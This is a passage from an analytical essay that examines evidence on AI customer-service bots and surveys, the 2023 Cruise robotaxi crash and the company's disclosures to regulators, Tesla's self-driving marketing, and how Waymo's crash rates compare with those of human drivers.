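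Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers, including business buyers, in February and March 2026. Half found service easier when companies used generative AI. Only 7% had used a company's chatbot in their most recent contact, although 49% said they would have been willing to use one if offered. Gartner attributes the gap to memories of bad chatbot experiences, though some of these customers may have dealt with companies that had no chatbot. Only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. People who gave up on a bad chatbot in 2023 won't find out that its successor works, which may explain why the use of company chatbots has not measurably changed since 2022, even though the technology has improved enormously.

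Among these sponsors, Qualtrics, Pega and Gladly sell competing customer-service software, and Gartner sells advice to the managers who buy it. They benefit if managers believe that most existing bots are bad and that better ones are for sale. So does Parloa, which builds AI agents for call centres and commissioned a poll of 1,001 American adults. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent*, reports that more than half of them had tried to get round a bot, many by shouting "human" or "person" at it, but that 85% would probably accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Gradient Labs, another seller, claims, by contrast, that its AI agents get higher ratings than human teams. According to Compare the Cloud's *Customers Rate AI Support Higher When They Don't Know It's AI*, this is true only of customers who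 don't know they are talking to AI.

Comparing bots with people would be hard even in a survey with no sponsor, because companies give the two groups different problems. In the invented example below, the bot is worse than people at both easy and hard problems, but its overall record looks better because it gets mostly easy ones.

| | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | All problems solved |
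|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 720 of 900 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 74% |
| People | 90 of 100 (90%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 54% |

The bias can also go the other way, for example if customers use a bot only at night, when nobody can fix a hard problem. Qualtrics' *The future of customer service* (2026), based on 7,001 consumers, gives AI agents the lowest score of any channel for understanding the customer's issue. But the score was 4.08, against an average of 4.16, and a slightly different mix of problems could easily account for the difference. AI also tied for the highest score on friendliness.

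Respondents may also compare the bot with an ideal human agent who answers at once. In Parloa's poll, 26% named a bot that doesn't understand them as their worst annoyance, but 23% named long hold times. Some bots replace automated phone menus rather than people. *Voice-based AI in call center customer service* studied a telecommunications company that made this change.

### Experiments that compare bots with people

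The remedy is to take similar problems and let chance decide whether an AI or a person answers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report an experiment of this kind at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. One of the five authors works for Alibaba. The company first sorted its customer-service chats into standard problems, which its new AI agent could attempt, and all others. It then randomly divided 647 service workers into two groups. For 17 days in August 2024, the AI answered the standard chats of one group while the workers watched and could take over. Workers in the other group answered the same sort of chat themselves. The researchers also had data from the two weeks before, when nobody had the AI, so they could calculate:

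effect of the AI = (change in the AI group) − (change in the other group)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected everyone, such as a sale that brought in more complaints.

The AI made standard chats 17% shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to contact Taobao again about the same problem within a week. But they rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The workers' other chats, which the AI did not handle, got slightly shorter, and ratings for them rose by 0.09, apparently because the workers could give them more attention. Standard chats made up only 6% of the total, so the overall effect on ratings was too small to detect.

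Wang and colleagues then examined 11,069 chats that the AI began, and matched each with a similar chat that a person handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Chat length | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 |
| Software passed on a problem beyond the AI's ability | 44% | +19% | no clear change |
| Software passed on a frustrated customer | 9% | +41% | −0.93 |
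| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −0.52 |

When the AI finished a chat alone, customers saved a lot of time and came back no more often than those who had talked to a person, but they liked the service much less. The researchers suspect the AI's manner was the reason. If so, the loss was real but minor, and it would be harsh to call it extraction. The loss was clearer for frustrated customers, whose chats took longer and who were 6 percentage points more likely to have to contact Taobao again.

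The workers who took over from the AI in these cases replied more slowly and wrote less than they did after other handovers. Taobao's pay scheme may have contributed. It paid workers per standard chat and seems to have reserved its quality bonus for other chats, so a worker earned little by helping an angry customer. The comparison also has a weakness, because customers did not become frustrated at random. Some of them might have been just as unhappy with a person, and the matching can't fully correct for that.

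A person had to take over 65% of the chats that the AI began. That share would probably be lower today, because AI agents have improved a great deal since August 2024. The human service had flaws too, since 43% of all chats in the data led to another contact within a week, and people had handled nearly all of them. More importantly, every AI chat had a worker standing by, which is the arrangement that harms customers least. The experiment could not show what happens when a company leaves customers alone with the bot, and few companies would volunteer to let researchers measure that.

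Late handovers from AI to people also caused trouble in debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, using a randomised experiment and a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. AI callers were substantially worse than humans at getting borrowers to pay. Replacing the AI with a person after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the late payment, and they were more likely to miss others. A lender loses money when its bot fails in this way, so it has more reason to notice than an airline whose bot wrongly talks customers out of a refund.

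Wu and Zhu (2026), in *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, have registered a study design that controls the problem more tightly. They write each customer's demands on a card, hire students to play the customers, and use a fixed procedure to assign the cards to AI or human agents. This should make the comparison fairer, although the students are unlikely to get as upset as people who have lost money.

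### Customers with AI of their own

Customers also use AI that the company does not control. Gartner found that the use of outside tools such as ChatGPT for service problems nearly doubled in a year. Among customers who use generative AI, 58% have had it complete a task for them, as have 74% of business customers. An earlier Gartner survey, cited by TechCentral, found that more than half of service journeys start on platforms outside the company.

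This could work against extraction by making complaints cheaper. Roughly speaking, it pays a customer to complain when:

chance of success × sum at stake > hours needed × value of an hour

If a company wrongly charges a $60 fee and the customer has an 80% chance of getting it back, a complaint is worth $48 on average. Finding the rule, writing the letter and chasing a reply might take three hours. For a customer who values an hour at $20, that time is worth $60, so the customer will let the company keep the money. If an AI tool cuts the work to half an hour, the time is worth only $10. More people will then complain, and errors in the company's favour will become less profitable. An assistant that read the policy page could also have warned Moffatt before the flight that the page contradicted the chatbot.

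Nobody seems to have measured whether customers who use AI recover more money. Gartner counted only how many used it. Outside tools usually can't see a customer's account or issue a refund, so the customer still needs the company to act. A company that receives ten times as many complaints may respond with a bot that rejects them. The tools also make mistakes. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, Air Canada is responsible for the information on its own website, so a customer whom ChatGPT misinforms about bereavement fares would have no similar claim against the airline.

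### Laws on reaching a person

Spain's customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), took effect on 28 December 2025. Companies may use bots but must provide a person to any customer who asks for one, according to a summary by the legal publisher Tirant (2025). The law also sets standards for waiting times, so companies can't comply by leaving callers on hold. It covers large companies and suppliers of basic services, which Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* lists as water, energy, passenger transport, post, communications and finance. The law firm Garrigues points out that the law still applies to a company that outsources its call centre.

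However, existing industry-specific rules take precedence, especially in finance and telecommunications, where the new law only fills gaps. Customers in these industries often find it hard to switch providers, so they may need the right most. In the Qualtrics survey, satisfaction improved most in industries where customers can easily switch, such as fast food and online shopping, and more slowly in public utilities.

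Spanish companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt (KPMG, 2026), so a proper comparison of service before and after the deadline has to wait until 2027. In preparation, a ministry issued rules in April 2026 on telephone numbers for customer-service lines (BOE, 2026). Researchers could use Choi and colleagues' method to compare companies just above and just below the 250-employee threshold, provided they choose companies that the law's other tests don't cover.

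The European Union has a narrower rule in Directive 2023/2673, on financial services sold at a distance. When a seller uses online tools such as chatbots, a consumer can insist on talking to a human before signing a contract, and after signing only in justified cases. Member states had to apply the rule from 19 June 2026. In the United States, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. If passed, the bill would require companies to disclose when a caller is talking to AI and to transfer callers who ask to a person in the United States.

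These laws mainly target companies that save money by refusing to pass the bot's failures on to staff. They would not have been enough for Moffatt, who did reach people at Air Canada. On the day of the booking, a telephone representative quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way, and the tribunal saw no evidence that this person had mentioned the rule against claiming the fare after the trip. The representative who later admitted the chatbot's error did not refund the difference. A right to reach a person helps customers much more if that person knows the policy and has the authority to pay.

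## Cruise, Tesla and the sale of unproven driverless cars

Moffatt had chosen to fly with Air Canada, but a driverless car can injure people who have no dealings with the company that runs it, as happened in San Francisco in October 2023. The car belonged to Cruise, a local company that General Motors (GM) had acquired in 2016. In June 2022 Cruise began charging for rides in driverless cars. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, authorised Cruise and its rival Waymo to run driverless cars in the city, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements before allowing any expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

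### The collision of 2 October 2023

The fullest account is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the commission. Cruise and GM commissioned it from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and it includes a crash analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. At about 9:30 p.m., a woman was crossing Fifth Street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

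| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake, from 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.8 | The Cruise car stops, with the woman underneath |
| +8.8 | It stops again, after dragging her about 20 feet |

Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking the moment she landed to avoid touching her. Drivers usually need more than a second to react, so a human would probably have hit her too. But an attentive human would have known something had happened and stayed stopped.

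The car moved again because its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. After a side collision, the car was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. One camera showed the woman's legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never identified them as part of a person. It finally stopped the car because it mistook the resistance of her body against the left rear wheel for a mechanical fault.

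### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed officials that day. Cruise's representatives planned to show a 45-second video of the accident to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, and to answer questions. Poor internet connections probably prevented the officials from seeing all of the video clearly. They didn't ask about the dragging and Cruise's representatives didn't mention it, although it was described in notes from a preparatory meeting as "the biggest issue". That afternoon the video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport officials, who saw the dragging and asked about it.

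The California DMV's account is harsher. According to its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage DMV staff saw ended at the car's first stop, and they learned of the second movement from another agency. They received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permit, saying that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

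Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video the DMV had seen. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that employees had meant to mislead anyone. But Cruise and GM were the law firm's clients, and it did not interview the regulators. Cruise nevertheless later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise's written reports one day and ten days after the crash had left out the dragging. Yet it had also given NHTSA the full video on the first day, which would have been odd if it had planned to hide the dragging for good. Most likely, some employees hoped nobody would notice and had not settled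 on what to do if somebody did.

Reporters learned even less. Cruise's executives were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. They showed journalists a video that ended before the Cruise car touched the woman, and they kept showing it for hours after they had the full video.

### The fines and the closure

Cruise's fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million. It paid the CPUC $112,500, which was, according to Claims Journal (2024), the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it withheld information. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required regular reports and quarterly meetings for at least two years. The criminal case added $500,000. Cruise also settled with the injured woman, according to an ABC7 News headline.

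Losing the permit hurt Cruise much more than the fines did. It stopped driverless service in every city, recalled the software in 950 cars, and cut its workforce by 24%. It later resumed some driving with humans at the wheel. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand the business in an increasingly competitive market. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year, and the three fines together equalled less than one day of those savings.

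Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 and brought in less than $500 million in revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. The same article puts GM's total investment at $2.4 billion, while Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) puts it at more than $10 billion. The lower figure may exclude money GM spent covering Cruise's losses.

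### Remote assistance

After the suspension, the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff had to help its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, and many people concluded that humans had been driving them. Remote assistance differs from remote driving because the car's software still does the steering and braking. When the software can't determine what to do, for example at a blocked lane, it sends a request to an operations centre. An employee looks at the camera images and confirms that the car may proceed, or suggests a route.

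Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wrote that the cars received such help 2–4% of the time, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. Teslarati reports that he said the Times figure counted every help session a car started. The two figures are compatible, since a car at a city speed of 10 mph takes 15 to 30 minutes to cover 2.5 to 5 miles, and 2–4% of that time is 18 to 72 seconds.

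Cruise employed one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. These figures also allow a rough check on whether the assistants could have been driving:

share of an assistant's time in use = cars per assistant × share of time each car needs help

With 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time, an assistant is busy 30% of the time. With 20 cars that each need help 4% of the time, the assistant is busy 80% of the time. One person can handle that many short requests but can't drive 20 cars at once. The collision also suggests that the assistants were not driving and that the car made the mistake itself. According to notes of an internal interview in the report that Cruise commissioned, one assistant in Arizona saw and heard the impact, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over".

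All this relies on Cruise's own figures. A service can also need a lot of labour even if nobody drives remotely. The Times counted about 1.5 operations workers for every Cruise car, so the company had not eliminated much of the work of running a taxi. Waymo seems to need fewer assistants. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. But when Senator Markey's office asked seven operators in 2026 how often their staff intervene, all seven, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to answer. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the software is improving or the staff are working faster.

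### Tesla's "Full Self-Driving"

Cruise's investors paid for its research, while Tesla got its customers to pay for some of its own. In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware they needed to drive themselves, and began selling the future software as an option called "Full Self-Driving" for $3,000 on top of a $5,000 driver-assistance package. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true. Tesla raised the price of the option to $15,000 in 2022 and cut it to $8,000 in 2024, when it also offered the software for $99 a month. It stopped selling the option outright in February 2026 and now only rents the software.

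The software that owners received can steer, brake and change lanes, and it has improved a great deal, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the name in 2024. In January 2025 Musk admitted that buyers with an older computer in their cars would need it replaced for unsupervised driving, which contradicted the 2016 announcement.

The California DMV accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot", its basic driver-assistance system, and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla answered that it told drivers to stay attentive, much as Air Canada had pointed to the correct policy on another page. An administrative judge found the marketing deceptive and recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. In December 2025, more than three years after the accusation, the DMV accepted the finding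 but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in California and avoided the suspension in February 2026. It has sued to overturn the finding. The case did not get buyers their money back.

The *Benavides* case concerned a death. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, died, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo suffered severe injuries. McGee admitted that he had been careless, and he had his foot on the accelerator. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it could not handle. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the blame to Tesla:

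Tesla's share = 33% of $129 million in compensation + $200 million in punitive damages ≈ $243 million

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The verdict shows that a jury will hold a company partly responsible when a driver trusts its product too much. It is not evidence of how well "Full Self-Driving" works, because Autopilot was never meant to drive unsupervised.

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a few cars and an employee supervising in each. The next month Musk predicted that the service would probably reach half the American population by the end of the year, but it fell far short. In January 2026, nine years after it began charging customers for promised self-driving, Tesla started offering some rides in Austin without an employee on board. Its ride service in the San Francisco area still used human drivers then because Tesla had no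 permit to carry passengers there without them.

### Two readings of Cruise

Doctorow discusses Cruise in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide*. He thinks GM was gambling on its share price. Investors pay more for a dollar of profit at a technology company than at an old car maker, because they expect the profit to grow:

value of a company = yearly profit × what investors pay per dollar of profit

Suppose a car maker earns $10 billion a year and investors pay $6 per dollar of profit. The company is worth $60 billion. If driverless taxis lead investors to pay $12, the company is worth $120 billion on the same profit. GM could then have used its expensive shares to hire engineers and buy start-ups until it became a technology company. If that failed, Doctorow says, insiders could still have sold their shares at a high price.

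Doctorow's argument would explain why GM kept funding a business with so little revenue, and perhaps why Cruise's executives worried more about headlines than about telling regulators everything. It fits less well with GM's $10 billion loss, since a company that only wanted to impress investors could have done so with a few demonstration cars. Any such plan also failed, since GM's shares mostly sold for less than ten times its yearly profit while it owned Cruise. Evidence that executives sold unusual numbers of shares after announcements about Cruise would strengthen Doctorow's case, but he would still have to explain why the company ran taxis without drivers.

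His theory fits Tesla better. Musk said in 2022 that solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being worth a lot of money and being worth basically zero. For years, investors have paid far more for a dollar of Tesla's profit than for a dollar of GM's, and forecasts of robotaxis are one of the main reasons.

Cruise can also be read as a case where the system worked, because regulators and the market removed an unsafe operator. The DMV acted three weeks after the collision, Cruise fixed the software, and GM gave up when it could not compete. Waymo kept its permits in the same city under the same rules, and was expanding into more cities when GM left, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. Regulators evidently did not oppose driverless cars in general.

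However, the state had authorised Cruise's service only two months before the collision, over the city's objections. The DMV relied on Cruise for the video and on another agency to learn what it showed. The suspension was open-ended, so Cruise could have returned if GM had been willing to pay, and GM gave financial reasons for leaving.

It isn't clear that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. The company said this was its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. One injury gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million. The car's behavior after the impact and Cruise's failure to explain it were better grounds for the DMV's suspension, because a regulator can't assess a company's safety if the company leaves out the worst part of an accident.

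A combination of the two readings seems more plausible than either alone. GM may have hoped for a higher share price and also seriously tried to build a taxi service, then lost it because Cruise mishandled one accident and couldn't catch up afterward.

### Who paid

Cruise's passengers paid for rides and got them. The investors who lost money had mostly known the investment was risky. Microsoft, for example, wrote off about $800 million on its stake when GM withdrew. A failed investment is extraction only if somebody misled the investors and gained from it. According to Smart Cities Dive, Cruise disclosed in January 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, was investigating the accident, but an investigation is not proof of wrongdoing. Cruise lost far more than it gained from hiding the dragging. The clearest victim was the woman the car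 dragged, who had never agreed to take part in a test.

Tesla's early buyers have the strongest complaint of extraction in these cases. Someone who bought the self-driving option for $10,000 in late 2020 and kept the car for five years could have rented the software for $5,940 at the later price of $99 a month. The extra $4,060 paid for the promise that the car would drive itself, a promise Tesla did not keep in that time. The true loss may be larger, since the software could do much less in 2020 than in 2024, or smaller, since the option may have raised the car's resale price. Some buyers knew the risk and enjoyed trying each new version. But Tesla had the money from the start, so it had less reason to hurry than a company paid on delivery.

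Many of Tesla's investors did well because its shares rose for years despite the missed dates. Benavides and Angulo had bought nothing from the company and did not share in its gains. A road user can't avoid a company's experiments by choosing another brand, so competition protects pedestrians even less than it protects locked-in customers. Pedestrians depend on permits, accident reports and courts.

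These cases are weak evidence about the limits of AI. The Cruise car dragged a woman because it misclassified the collision and its map was mislabelled, and the company wrote a software update to prevent it from happening again. Tesla's delays are partly due to its choice to rely on cameras and on computers it had already sold. Waymo, which uses more sensors and detailed maps, was giving over 400,000 rides a week by February 2026. Musk's forecasts were wrong by years, which is a good reason to distrust the next date from him or from any other seller who takes payment in advance. Whether a more capable system can be built is a separate question, which people can study by testing systems whose makers have promised nothing.

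## What Waymo's driverless service gives and takes

Waymo, the rival that kept its San Francisco permits when Cruise lost its own, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. By the summer of 2026 anyone could hail its cars in more than ten American cities. Unlike its competitors, Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver. Calculating a crash rate requires that mileage, so Waymo's service is the easiest to compare with human driving.

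### The crash record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, which are miles with no human driver or safety operator in the car. Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its headline figures are a percentage and a number of crashes avoided. Those two are enough to work out the rest:

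expected crashes = crashes avoided ÷ reduction

For serious injuries, 55 crashes avoided at a 94.8% reduction means that human drivers would have had about 58, and Waymo's cars had 3.

| Crashes causing | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag to deploy in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
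| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up about a fifth of the injury crashes avoided. So third parties, who had no say in Cruise's experiments, are among the main beneficiaries of Waymo's experiments.

The 95% is less exact than it looks because it rests on only three crashes. If chance alone explains the variation in such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The percentage has also risen over time without any fall in the number of crashes. Waymo reported 35 fewer serious crashes in its figures to December 2025, a 92% reduction. To March 2026 it reported 45 fewer, a 94% reduction, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*. Both sets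 of figures also imply three actual crashes. The reduction rose from 92% to 95% because the cars drove another 100 million miles without adding to that count, while people would have had about 20 serious crashes over the same distance.

At Waymo's earlier rate, one or two more would have been normal, so a period with none isn't suspicious. But Waymo takes this category from police reports, which it has to request, and it marks a crash as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived. The count of three could therefore still rise to four or five.

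### How Waymo estimates human crashes

Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too little to compare. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

Waymo next adjusts the human crash rate for unreported crashes. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Waymo itself must report every crash with an alleged injury. The correction raises the human injury rate by almost half, but without it the reduction would still be 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported.

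Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A Waymo car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same record, so comparing it with one crash in 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as it is.

The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault, for both Waymo and human drivers. This avoids disputes about blame, but it mixes the car's driving with everybody else's. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of 183, were rear-end collisions. That type fell by only 48%, against 96% for collisions between vehicles at junctions. A car can avoid running a red light, but it can do little to stop a distracted driver from hitting it from behind. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including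 in Atlanta* (2026) cites an independent study in which Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, while others rear-ended them 40% less often.

### Which drivers Waymo replaces

The benchmark averages over all drivers, including drunk, sleepy and distracted ones. That is the right comparison for Waymo's effect on a city if its cars replace a random sample of the city's driving. A passenger who would otherwise have taken an Uber with a sober, experienced driver gains less safety. Waymo says no public data is good enough to compare its cars with taxis or ride-hailing. It also can't adjust the benchmark for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

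Waymo's cars drive without passengers between rides, when a crash can injure fewer people, but this can't explain much of the fall in injury crashes. The figures include injuries to anybody in the crash. A Waymo's airbags also deploy whether or not it has passengers, and airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes.

Empty miles complicate Waymo's September 2026 claim that "at least 841 people" avoided injury. The estimate is cautious in assuming one injured person per crash, but not in assuming that people would otherwise have driven every mile Waymo's cars drove. If 40% of the miles were empty, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.12 per million miles with a passenger. That is 70% lower than the rate of 3.77 for people driving their own cars, instead of 82% lower. Uber drivers also travel empty between rides, so the adjustment mostly disappears for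 passengers who switch from Uber. A ride that replaces a bus journey probably adds a little risk. Still, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

### Why deaths are hard to compare

Waymo publishes no separate comparison of deaths, because people rarely kill anyone per mile driven. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves on this measure. If a car has no fatal crashes at all, the distance that shows with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as people is roughly:

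miles needed = 3 ÷ deaths per mile for human drivers

At the American rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles. Waymo had driven almost exactly that far by June 2026, but its cars had been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit the rider, who died. The Waymo cars don't seem to have caused either crash, but a count that ignores fault has to include both.

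At the national rate, we would expect about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so two deaths don't show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous. That estimate is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. A better comparison needs several times the mileage, but serious injuries have fallen, so deaths probably have too.

### Who did the studies

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied Waymo's method to the service's first 56.7 million miles. Kristofer Kusano and five co-authors, all from Waymo, wrote the paper, and *Traffic Injury Prevention* published it after peer review. They sorted crashes into 11 types. Relative to the human benchmarks, collisions between vehicles at junctions fell the most, and injuries from crashes that involved no other vehicle also fell significantly.

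The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers. These claims are demands for payment by other people, so they reflect blame in a way that crash counts don't. According to CleanTechnica (2025), Waymo had 9 claims for property damage and 2 for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. These were reductions of 88% and 92% from the human baseline, which imply that people would have had about 75 and 25 claims over the same distance. Swiss Re's data on human drivers covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Compared with people driving recent car models, which have better safety equipment, Waymo still had 86% and 90% fewer claims. Waymo lists the study as under review, while an earlier study of 3.8 million miles has passed peer review.

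All this research involved Waymo. Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations, and that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo does publish its raw data, and outsiders have used it. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) describes how Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, spent weeks analyzing the data and found 91% fewer serious crashes. But anyone who reanalyzes the data still relies on Waymo's choices unless they build their own benchmark.

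The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers went through the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise and other companies filed from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, such as those with the automation switched off, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads, only 22% were judged reportable, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that was 68% fewer than human drivers had. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

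The two sources agree much less about San Francisco, where IIHS found a 35% reduction in reportable crashes and Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Part of the gap must come from IIHS including crashes that only damaged property. Waymo's estimate also depends on a very high benchmark for human drivers in the city, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own cars have similar rates in both cities. If its weighting by district overstates the human crash rate in San Francisco, it also overstates the reduction there. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers, but the sample was small.

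IIHS had to rely on the mileage that Waymo volunteers, and its comparison has some of the same limits as Waymo's own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the IIHS comparison leaves out freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing only the mix of crash types, and it covers every company that reports to NHTSA. If junction crashes fall faster than other types, they should become a smaller share of the total. The results point in the same direction as Waymo's, but a comparison of shares can't show whether the total fell.

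*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise with human Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers over its first million or so driverless miles in the city, and Cruise had far more. The sample was small and included minor bumps, but it suggests that Waymo doesn't only outperform drunk and teenage drivers.

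Waymo's cars almost certainly injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same kinds of street. The exact percentage reduction is less certain, but a regulator could remove much of the doubt by requiring every operator to report its mileage.

### What crash counts leave out

A driverless car can break the law or block a street without hitting anyone. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. In Austin, the school district counted 19 illegal passes of its buses that autumn, five of them in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. A human driver with that record would probably have lost their licence. Waymo declined the district's request to stop driving while children were getting on and off, and recalled the software of about 3,000 cars in December. The district then reported more violations. No bus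 passenger was harmed, so the table of crashes doesn't include any of these incidents.

Waymo had recalled its software at least three times before that, after its cars hit a towed pickup truck, a telephone pole, and gates and chains across roads. A software recall is usually an update that the company sends to every car within days, so it can correct a mistake across the fleet faster than anyone could retrain thousands of drivers. In Austin, however, the first attempt failed.

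The data does include the January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, California, presumably as one of the seven pedestrian injuries. A Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a primary school at drop-off time, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. The energy of an impact grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But the model assumes the human was also driving at 17 mph. Some drivers would have slowed down on seeing children, parked cars and a crossing guard, and NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the Waymo should have done so.

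Emergency services have complained for longer. By August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had logged more than 50 incidents that year in which Cruise or Waymo cars got in its way. A patient could die because a car held up an ambulance for two minutes, without the incident appearing in any crash report.

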